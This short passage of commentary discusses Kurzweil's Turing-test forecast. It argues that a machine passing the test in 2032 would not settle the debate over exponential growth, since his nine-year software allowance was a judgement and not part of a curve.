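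If a machine passes the test in 2032, three years late, that will also do little to settle the argument about exponential growth. Kurzweil's nine-year allowance for software was a judgement rather than part of a curve, so the delay could mean that computing was late, that the software was late, or only that the judges were stricter than he expected.
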